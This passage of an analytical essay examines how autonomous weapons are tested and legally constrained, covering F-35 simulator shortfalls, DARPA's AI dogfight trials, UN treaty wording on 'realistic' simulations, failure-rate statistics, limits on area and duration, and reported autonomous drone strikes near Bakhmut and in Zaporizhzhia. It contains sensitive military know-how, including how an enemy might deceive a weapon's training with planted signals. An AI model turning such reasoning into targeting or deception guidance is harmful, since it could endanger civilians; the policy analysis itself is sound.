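By 2020 the F-35 simulator was more than three years late. Testers completed all 64 missions in September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that they began with 65 known deficiencies in the simulator still uncorrected. The results could still be useful, because a simulator only has to be adequate for its purpose, but someone had to judge whether any of the 65 deficiencies would change them. In the Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*, Trey Rawls, who commanded the Air Force's operational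 test centre, called the simulator the only place for very realistic advanced training and complex testing in secure conditions.

Keeping the simulator up to date has been harder than completing the first tests. Each new version of the aircraft's software needs a matching model. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* for fiscal year 2025 describes a version that first flew in December 2021. Its developers planned three iterations and needed at least 13. Testers wrote 17 reports on faults in that version during the year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A simulator using an older model would have shown those functions working.

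The developers did not expect the matching model to be accredited until the fiscal year that began in October 2026, nearly five years after the software first flew. They had contracted for only two more models after that, the first due the following year. DOT&E considered this unacceptable because it wants a model for every release.

The munitions would avoid part of this delay if engineers could load each night's software directly into the simulator, but engineers would still have to update the opponent models. DOT&E has recommended in successive annual reports that the F-35 simulator should be able to imitate the effects of cyberattacks during mission rehearsals. Until it can, the simulated enemy cannot hack, although everyone involved knows that a real enemy might. Testers sometimes know what is missing from an opponent model but have not had the time or money to add it.

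### DARPA's dogfights

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested air-combat AI first in simulators and then in real aircraft. In its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems beat programs from other teams and then won all five of its fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. All the fights took place in a simulator, and the program received its opponent's exact position, which no pilot has in a real fight.

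In December 2022 DARPA began flying AI programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. The early flights used simulated enemies. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which he said were to be expected. Over 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the aircraft fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot, but DARPA did not announce who won.

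These trials support the use of simulation up to a point. Programs that had learned largely in simulators could fly and fight in a real aircraft, and engineers could correct them between flights. Developers also change software to improve it, so the number of changed lines does not measure how wrong the simulators were. But the conditions were favourable because aerodynamics is a mature science, the Americans know the F-16 thoroughly, and the human opponents were colleagues with no secret equipment. The commander of the munitions faces an enemy with good reason to withhold the data needed for an accurate simulation.

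### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires developers to show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A simulation with a scripted jammer would hardly meet that standard, because the jammer would not adapt to the weapon.

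The directive does not specify how many adversaries testers must try or how long each may search for a weakness. In Go, a defence that withstood every known attack could still fail against a newly trained adversary, so a test's result depends heavily on how much effort the testers put into playing the enemy. Testers must also decide in advance which countermeasures are "realistic and practicable", and they may wrongly dismiss a dangerous one.

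Meeting the standard takes people who can question the developers' assumptions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. DOT&E reports that the separate team testing the F-35 carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal year 2025, mainly because it had lost staff. A smaller office may concentrate on the most important programmes. But computers cannot make up for missing testers, because the table above shows that extra simulation runs add almost nothing when the uncertainty is about what the enemy might do.

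### The argument over "realistic" simulations

Governments discussed simulation at the final session of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Under the group's December 2025 draft, states should conduct testing and evaluation of these weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". In August 2026 the ICRC defended a later version, under which testing should take place in "realistic and variable operational environments".

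By 2 September the chair had removed the word "realistic". According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting, the chair explained that earlier changes were meant to confine testing to simulations, so that battlefields would not become testing grounds, but that it was unclear what counted as a realistic simulation. Delegations then proposed several alternatives:

| Speaker | Position on the text | Consequence for the munitions |
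|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Australia and Mexico | Simulations should be "realistic" | The simulated enemy would have to jam and deceive as a real one does |
| United Kingdom | Simulations only "when necessary" | Live trials could be enough if they established the expected performance |
| Utrecht University | Testing in "representative and anticipated" environments | Engineers would have to cover the range of places and jammers they expect |
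| ICRC | Simulations representative of the expected environment, as far as feasible | Much the same, with allowance for what engineers can achieve |
| United States | Testing, including simulations, to assess reliability | Engineers would measure how often the munitions identify and strike correctly |
| Spain | A plain reference to testing and evaluation | The state would choose the method |

The delegates who supported the word "realistic" had different reasons. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Ukraine's delegate said that simulations must "reproduce the actual circumstances of use" so that states can verify compliance with the law. Australia's delegate saw simulations as a way to build confidence in the weapon and inform human judgement. Mexico's delegate wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

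Ukraine's standard is the most demanding. If read literally, nobody can meet it before a war or even a battle, because the actual circumstances include whatever the enemy is keeping secret. Mexico's is more achievable because engineers can include surprises in a simulation without knowing which surprise will occur, for example by letting a separate team invent jamming that the developers have not seen.

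The British proposal is sensible for some weapons. If a gun defends a ship against a few types of missile with known flight paths, its users may learn all they need to know from live firing. The proposal suits the munitions less well, because no one could fly enough missions to measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent against ten types of jammer.

Ireland's delegate made the opposite point to Britain's, saying that purely virtual simulations would not be enough for robust testing. The two positions are compatible, because the munitions need both simulation and live flights. A simulator that nobody has compared with live flights may be wrong by the same amount in every run, and live flights are too few to find rare failures.

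Utrecht University's speaker objected to the deletion of "variable". Without that word, a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of environments unlike those in which it would fight. "Representative" is a better word than "realistic" because it has a fairly definite meaning in statistics, which is that the sample should resemble the conditions of use. The rule of three depends on this resemblance. But "anticipated" restricts the duty to conditions that somebody expects. A state could fully meet that duty and still face the 5 per cent chance of an enemy outside the models.

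The American wording matches what simulations can provide, since a reliability figure applies only to stated conditions. The American delegate also rejected an "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because the law of war contains no such rule. But a commander who knows only that the munitions were reliable against ten listed jammers has to understand something about the munitions to judge whether an eleventh jammer would affect their reliability.

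Russia suggested "simulations in the operational environment", and India supported the phrase. Brazil had wanted to keep "realistic" but could accept the chair's text. It warned against any change that might suggest testing weapons in real operations. The Russian phrase could be read that way, although Russia's delegate presented it as a clarification that testing would take place in simulations. However, combat supplies the best data on the enemy's jammers. Engineers can respect Brazil's concern by recording signals during a war and replaying them in the laboratory, without releasing an untested weapon.

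According to the United Nations transcript, the chair changed this part of the text again on 3 September. States would have to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and expected effects "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. A state that relies on simulation might therefore satisfy the new wording with a thorough test report that the commander never reads. The commander's own duties under the law of war would still require someone to explain what the report means for the attack at hand.

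### Whether simulation works only for simple weapons

In *Box IV*, a statement to the expert group in March 2026, the coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can give only indications of how "simpler, deterministic" autonomous weapons will behave. A deterministic weapon always does the same thing when its inputs and stored data are the same. The coalition said more complex weapons could not be reliably tested this way.

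Whether a system is deterministic does not settle whether simulation can replace predictability. Suppose the munitions choose their search routes at random. Nobody can predict a particular route, but engineers can simulate thousands of them and count how many end at a civilian transmitter. The rock–paper–scissors players whose learning became chaotic, by contrast, followed deterministic rules. A simulation could not forecast their moves far ahead, but it could estimate how often they chose each move.

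Complexity does not rule out simulation either. The 3/n calculation does not depend on how the software works, so it applies equally to ten lines of code and to a neural network with a billion weights, provided that the test missions are a fair sample of future missions. Tests of a simple weapon can fail this condition too. Patriot followed fixed rules, but tests built around heavy missile attacks would have been a poor guide to the 2003 war.

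The coalition's warning is more convincing as a statement about accuracy. The simulator that underestimates scores by 0.02 is harmless if no civilian transmitter scores above 0.60. If several score 0.78 or 0.79, just below the threshold, the same error can reverse the outcome of every pass. Complex, nonlinear software makes such reversals more likely, and engineers may not know which inputs are close to the threshold. Two simulations of 3,000 missions can therefore both end without a strike but provide very different assurance. Engineers should report the highest score that any civilian transmitter reached as well as the number of strikes, so that the commander knows whether the munitions came close to striking one.

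Complexity also increases the number of situations that a fair sample has to cover. Engineers can leave most signals out of the simulation when the weapon is a missile that homes in on a narrow band of frequencies, but they may not know which signals they can safely leave out when it uses a neural network.

The warning is strongest for weapons that learn in use. Engineers can simulate the learning, and could compare failure rates at minute 5 and minute 50. But because the enemy's moves shape what a munition learns, an error in the opponent model affects the munition's later decisions as well as its current one. An enemy trying to make it learn the wrong behavior will also choose a sequence of signals that random sampling is very unlikely to produce, so a clean record in the simulator would be weak evidence of how the munition would perform against that enemy.

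Stop Killer Robots is right to doubt that simulation can justify approving every weapon. But the line it draws would rule out some random and complex weapons that engineers can test well, and allow simple ones whose users have misjudged the setting. It matters more whether the simulation covers the real enemy's options and how much error the weapon can tolerate.

### Secret jammers and deliberate deception

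The enemy has some control over whether it matches the model, so the 5 per cent chance of an unmodelled enemy is not fixed. Armed forces keep certain radar and jammer settings, known as war reserve modes, for wartime so that nobody can record them in peacetime. The enemy will probably use such a mode when it matters most. An estimate of 5 per cent could therefore be reasonable for a minor raid but far too low for the first night of an offensive.

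Spying can make the estimate obsolete. If the enemy obtains the test report that reassured the commander, it can see which jammers were simulated and plan to use others.

An enemy can also put false information into the simulation. Suppose its radars transmit an unusual signal throughout a peacetime exercise. The engineers record the signal, add it to the opponent models and train the munitions to recognise it. In war, the enemy attaches cheap transmitters with the same signal to decoys. The munitions perform well in the simulator but strike the decoys in battle, so the attack yields less military advantage than the commander expected. If the signal also resembles a civilian transmitter's, the training may have increased the danger to civilians.

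Reconnaissance just before an attack can reduce the doubt. Suppose a drone listening over the area would detect an unfamiliar jammer 80 per cent of the time if there were one, and never gives a false alarm. If it detects nothing, the chance of an unmodelled jammer falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent:

0.05 × 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.010

The ceiling on the failure rate falls from 5.1 to about 1.1 per cent, which no amount of simulation could have achieved. But the drone can detect a jammer only when it is transmitting. If the crew keep the jammer switched off until the munitions arrive, the lack of a signal is no evidence that the jammer is absent, and the ceiling stays at 5.1 per cent.

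### Testing against opponents the developers have not seen

The other term in the calculation is the failure rate against an unmodelled enemy. Nobody knew anything about this rate, so the ceiling of 5.1 per cent assumed it could be 100 per cent. Engineers can try to learn something about it by training the munitions against many varied opponents and then testing them against others left out of the training.

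For example, a separate team could design 29 new jamming tactics and keep them secret from the developers. If the munitions fly one simulated mission against each and never strike a civilian site, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate against new tactics is about 10 per cent, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The overall ceiling then falls to about 0.6 per cent:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

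These 29 missions have lowered the ceiling far more than 297,000 extra missions against the familiar opponents would. With only five new tactics, the upper limit against them would be 45 per cent and the overall ceiling about 2.3 per cent. Each tactic counts once, however many missions the engineers run against it. The engineers also can't reuse a tactic once the developers have seen it and corrected the software, so the separate team has to keep inventing new ones.

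The calculation optimistically assumes that the enemy's next idea is a random draw from the same collection as the team's. The team members may have attended the same schools and read the same intelligence reports as the developers, and they will miss what both groups consider impossible. A real enemy also searches for the most effective tactic, while tests against the 29 tactics measure the munitions' average performance. Training against varied opponents did not protect the fighting-game programs from such a search.

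The separate team can reduce this weakness by searching as an enemy would, with copies of the munitions' software and enough time and computing power to look for a signal that defeats it. If the team finds one, the engineers learn of a danger that thousands of ordinary missions might have missed. If it doesn't, they know roughly how much effort the munitions can withstand, but they can't give the commander a percentage, because a search for the worst case is not a random sample. The commander would have to judge whether the enemy could search longer or better than the team did.

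## Whether limits on use can make up for missing knowledge

A commander who cannot judge how hard the enemy has searched for a weakness may still be able to limit the damage if the enemy finds one. Similarly, someone who lights a firework on a raft in the middle of an empty lake does not need to know which way it will fly. People who would rely on limits therefore reject premise 2, that the commander must know how the weapon will act.

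The ICRC also wants limits, because it thinks a commander can judge every possible strike in advance only if strict constraints reduce the possible outcomes. For the weapons it would still allow, it proposes limits on area, duration, scale and type of target. It would also require human supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or, where necessary, a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or neutralise itself.

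### What each limit replaces

With each limit, the commander can stop asking one question but has to answer another, which is usually easier:

| Limit | In the radar example | What the commander no longer has to predict | What the commander has to know instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The munitions search a smaller zone | Where else they might go | Who is in the zone, and whether the munitions will stay there |
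| Duration | Ten minutes instead of an hour | How people and jammers will move later on | Whether every munition disarms on time |
| Number of attacks | Two munitions instead of 20 | How often a shared flaw would repeat itself | How much harm one strike can do |
| Type of target | Only air-defence radars | Whether a target will lose its military status before the strike | What else resembles a radar to the sensors |
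| Human supervision | An operator watches every dive | How the software will classify every signal | Whether the operator will have a picture and enough time |
| Ability to abort | The operator can recall the munitions | Whether the situation will change after launch | Whether the command will get through |

A shorter mission gives the enemy less time to adapt. An enemy with three choices each minute has 59,049 possible sequences of moves in ten minutes (3¹⁰) and about 4 × 10²⁸ in an hour. The hundred fast computers from the simulation example could simulate all 59,049 in about an hour, but the simulations would still leave out any move that nobody had modelled.

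Limiting the number of munitions helps even if they all share a flaw. Suppose the 50 civilians are spread evenly around five transmitters. Two munitions can hit at most two transmitters, so they can kill at most 20 people, even if the software mistakes every transmitter for a radar. Two munitions are unlikely to open a gap in the air defences, but the commander could release munitions in pairs and send a reconnaissance drone to see what each pair hit before releasing the next.

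Supervision and the ability to abort are less dependable against an enemy with jammers. Suppose an operator with a working video link stops 80 per cent of dives at wrong targets. If the link works half the time, whether or not the software is making an error, the operator stops 40 per cent. If the jamming that causes these errors also cuts the link, the operator stops none. Engineers could program the munitions to abort their attacks whenever they lose contact, but the enemy could then defeat them by jamming the link, which is the problem autonomy was supposed to solve.

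Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that once an enemy jams a drone, only what people entered before launch still matters for liability. The most dependable limits are therefore physical, such as giving a munition only enough fuel for ten minutes of flight, because enemy signals cannot extend them.

### Six civilians instead of 50

Suppose the commander redraws the search area so that it leaves out most of the transmitters and exposes at most six civilians. As before, a failed mission kills everyone exposed. At the top of the engineers' range, a failure rate of 20 per cent, the expected losses are:

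Original area: 0.20 × 50 = 10 deaths

Smaller area: 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 deaths

If the gap in the air defences is worth four expected deaths, the first attack is disproportionate at that failure rate and the second is not. The highest acceptable failure rate rises from 8 per cent in the first attack to about 67 per cent (4 ÷ 6) in the second. If the gap is worth six deaths, the commander can weigh the harm from the second attack without knowing the failure rate, because no more than six people can die.

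Testing could hardly achieve as much. To bring the expected loss in the original area down to 1.2 deaths, engineers would have to show that the failure rate was at most 2.4 per cent. That would take about 124 successful test missions in a row, because a weapon with a 2.4 per cent failure rate would have just under a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.976¹²⁴). The tests would also have to include the enemy's actual jamming.

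The smaller area may also contain fewer radars. If the attack would then justify only two expected deaths, the highest acceptable failure rate is 33 per cent, which is still above the engineers' upper limit but by a much smaller margin.

Limits on use can make up for missing knowledge only if the boundary works under jamming, no civilians move into the area, and the enemy does not place decoys beside the civilians already there.

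A munition that relies on satellite navigation may leave the area if the enemy falsifies the signals. A munition can instead estimate its position from its own accelerations, which no jammer can alter, but the error grows with time. If the error grows by up to 50 metres a minute, the munition could be 500 metres off course after ten minutes and three kilometres off after an hour. The commander should therefore also count the civilians outside the area who are within the distance the munition could drift. Engineers can measure this drift on a test range without knowing anything about the enemy's jammers, so it is much easier to predict than how the software will classify a signal.

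The count of six civilians can also become outdated after launch. For example, a bus carrying 20 people away from the fighting could enter the area. The commander may be able to foresee this from the roads and the time of day, and a shorter mission makes such an arrival less likely.

An enemy can also defeat the purpose of the limit by placing a decoy beside a farmhouse, which can draw a strike there even if the munitions navigate perfectly. Using civilians to shield military objects is unlawful, but under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, such violations do not release the attacker from its duties towards civilians.

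The expected loss changes as follows if one of the conditions fails:

| What happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1.2 |
| The munitions leave the area in one mission in ten, independently of other failures, and expose all 50 people | 2.1 |
| The same, but only in missions where the software also fails | 5.6 |
| A bus with 20 people enters the area | 5.2 |
| Decoys beside the six civilians raise the failure rate to 100 per cent | 6.0 |

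If the attack justifies at most four expected deaths, only the first two results are acceptable. The third is high because one jammer may confuse both the software and the navigation, so treating these failures as independent would be a mistake. A firm limit on the number of people exposed keeps decoys from raising the loss above six, but the other failures can break that limit.

A low expected loss can show that the harm would not be excessive, but the commander also has a duty not to attack indiscriminately. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers is indiscriminate if someone could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. By that reasoning, a one-in-five chance of striking a civilian transmitter could make the attack unlawful even if nobody lived nearby. The ICRC's proposed treaty would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where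 no civilians or civilian objects are present, so the presence of six civilians would rule out their use.

Supporters of reasonable judgement could reply that the commander is attacking the radars, and that mistaken strikes are incidental harm to be weighed, like the harm from stray shells. This is plausible when mistakes are rare, but harder to defend when they happen on one mission in five, because the commander then has good reason to expect them. Limits on use can fully replace knowledge of the software only where the weapon can reach nothing that would be unlawful to strike, as in the empty sea.

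### Only targets that are military by nature

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel that temporarily houses troops.

The ICRC gives two main reasons. The status of such objects can change between activation and strike, and judging that status may require knowledge of the enemy's intentions, which a target profile cannot capture. They are also harder to distinguish from civilian objects. A weapon triggered by the sound, shape and course of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one designed to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may also attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

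The UN expert group's drafts of May and December 2025 contained this restriction, but it was gone by July 2026. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked governments to restore it with the wording "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature."

The main objection is that armies depend heavily on objects that are not military by nature. They carry ammunition in ordinary trucks, cross civilian bridges and set up headquarters in hotels. Under the restriction, an attacker could still strike these objects, but a person would have to select each one. That requires a working data link, which the enemy may jam, or soldiers close enough to see the target. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako expects armed forces to keep arguing that autonomy offers speed, scale and survivability, and warns that commanders may come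 to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity.

The restriction could also give the enemy a reason to move its supplies into civilian vehicles, and it could rule out the less harmful of two weapons. In Wood's command centre example, the small drone would kill fewer civilians than the bomb, but the ICRC's proposals would forbid the drone because it selects people as targets.

These objections show that the restriction creates a real military disadvantage, though a smaller one now than it may be later. The ICRC points out that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets that are military by nature, and thinks the rule would work best if governments agreed on it before developing weapons for other targets. An army that already relied on autonomous weapons to stop supply trucks would find it much harder to give them up.

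The restriction does little for the commander in the radar example, whose munitions already have a target profile limited to objects that are military by nature. Limiting what people set a weapon to attack does not stop it from misidentifying a jammed transmitter as a radar. A target's military nature is also not always enough. An old radar in a museum may still match the profile, but destroying it would offer no definite military advantage.

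### The drone test near Bakhmut

The two cases from Ukraine that Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites also show what limits can and cannot do. In the first, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", with no connection to an operator and no video feed. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays this account, which the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave to *New Scientist* in June 2026, about two years after the deployment, at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

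The users apparently knew the area and the number of drones, and they expected the drones to attack whatever they detected. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Because nobody could supervise the drones or call them back, the limits on area and number were nearly the only controls on them.

Such limits may protect civilians if none are in the area, but they do not protect a soldier there who is wounded or trying to surrender. A smaller area exposes fewer soldiers to this danger but does not reduce the risk to each one. The ICRC notes that a soldier can become protected within seconds, and that a weapon may be unable to tell someone raising their hands from someone raising a rifle. It adds that using such weapons in swarms could violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

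The story comes from one man with a professional interest in drones, and the Ukrainian government has not officially confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal. If each drone struck a different target, the two soldiers and the truck account for only three of the ten drones. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Small Wars Journal reports what happened to the others, how large the area was, or how anyone checked for civilians beforehand. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to establish afterwards whether an attack was lawful.

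Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at an event indicated that the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The victims were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings of a *New York Times* investigation into the attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

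Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes how Ukrainian investigators think the drone worked. Operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and stored images of the terrain could keep it on course. Near the station, a small Nvidia computer was supposed to find a final target that it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. The drone flew in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals.

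So the operators knew the place and the kind of target, and presumably that civilians use petrol stations. Their limits were in some ways tighter than the radar commander's, since they had chosen one site and one category of target. But civilians were likely to be at that site, and without antennas the operators could not supervise the drone or abort the attack.

According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached its target. If so, better target recognition would not have saved the three people. Limiting where a weapon aims does not fully limit where it explodes, so a commander has to count the people along the approach as well as those beside the target. The ICRC's target restriction would have prohibited the attack, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature, though they could become a military objective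 if armed forces used them.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, each with an Nvidia computer inside, but Meduza notes that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model, but this does not establish what the software did. The experts say they examined the code and found the kinds of targets it was trained to attack.

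According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale. The operators may have had weeks of earlier flights to learn from, but a drone without an antenna cannot send back data showing why it missed. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the Ukrainians who examined them may know more about how they fail than the Russian units that launched them.

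### Whether the knowledge reaches the commander

Setting limits also requires information. A commander who limits use to a smaller area needs to know how far the munitions drift, and the engineers who measured the drift may be in another country.

The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem argues in *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI* that the law of war already requires states to gather much of this information. A shooter cannot control a bullet once it leaves the rifle, but does understand what affects its path. Users of an autonomous weapon may lack that understanding, so van Benthem wants states to build it up continuously.

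Van Benthem describes a loop between two kinds of duty. Duties to act, such as reviewing weapons and verifying targets, produce information. That information helps determine when duties to refrain, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, forbid an attack. Experience from attacks adds more information and may require new checks. In the radar example, a review would record that jamming can make a civilian transmitter score 0.81, and reconnaissance would find such transmitters in the search area. The commander would then know to redraw the area or call off the attack.

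Some of the information concerns choices engineers have already made in the software. Before Russia bombed the theatre in Mariupol in 2022, Ukrainians had written "children" in Russian outside its entrances. Van Benthem imagines an autonomous weapon carrying out a similar attack. What it did would depend on whether its sensors could detect the word, what it would infer from the word, how much risk of error its software allowed, and whether it could seek more information when in doubt. A commander who does not know how the engineers settled these questions cannot know what the weapon would do.

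Van Benthem also rejects "accident" as a legal excuse. Van Benthem attributes the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul in 2021 to faulty intelligence, flawed procedures, cognitive biases or a mixture of these. These cases are a reason to examine how an armed force handles information before blaming a mistake on the machine, although they aren't evidence of how autonomous weapons behave, because people chose the targets.

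The legal result may depend on whether a warning reached the commander. Van Benthem explains that, on a narrow interpretation, the ban on attacking civilians covers attackers who doubt a target's status and go ahead anyway. On a broad interpretation, which van Benthem has defended as a possibility, it also covers those who should have had doubts, given the information available. Suppose the manual contains a warning that jamming can turn the munitions towards civilian transmitters. A commander who reads the warning and ignores it could violate the ban on either interpretation, while one who never opens the manual could violate it only on the broad one.

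If the engineers never passed the warning on, the commander may have had no reason for doubt. But van Benthem treats these duties as binding the party to the conflict, and the engineers' knowledge may count as the party's own. The state could then be responsible for an attack even though the commander acted reasonably on the information headquarters had provided.

Armed forces can pass on what they know through training, written conditions of use and incident reports, but information can get lost in all three. Training can show commanders how a weapon fails, for instance in an exercise where the munitions dive on a civilian transmitter under jamming. But Small Wars Journal points out that military institutions developed around equipment that changes little during its service life, whereas a software update can change a weapon's capabilities within a week. Commanders may therefore have trained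 on a weapon that behaves differently from the one they now have.

The conditions that reviewers attach to an approval are useful only if a commander can check them. "Do not use where distortion may raise the similarity score above 0.80" is accurate, but a commander in the field cannot check it. A commander can apply "Do not use within five kilometres of a civilian transmitter while the enemy is jamming" with a map and a report from the signals unit. Reviewers should also give the reason for each condition, because a commander who knows it is better able to judge an unfamiliar jammer.

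Incident reports require someone to see what happened. The users in the Bakhmut test had to send other drones to find out, and those drones could show the results but not what the software had detected. If commanders cannot get data from the weapon itself, they need to include post-attack reconnaissance in the mission plan.

Even good procedures lose some warnings. Suppose a warning passes from engineers to reviewers, then to the people who write the manual, then to headquarters and finally to the commander. If nine out of ten warnings survive each of these four steps, only about 66 per cent arrive (0.9⁴). A commander who hears nothing should therefore not conclude that there is nothing to hear. If engineers find a serious weakness in 30 per cent of software updates, the chance that they have found one in the current update, given that no warning has arrived, is still about 13 per cent:

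0.30 × 0.34 ÷ (0.30 × 0.34 + 0.70) ≈ 0.13

Armed forces could avoid this ambiguity by sending a notice with every update, whether or not engineers have found a problem. The notice would name the software version, the jammers engineers tested it against and any new restrictions. A commander who received an update without a notice would know that information was missing and could ask for it, limit the weapon to a smaller area or choose another weapon.
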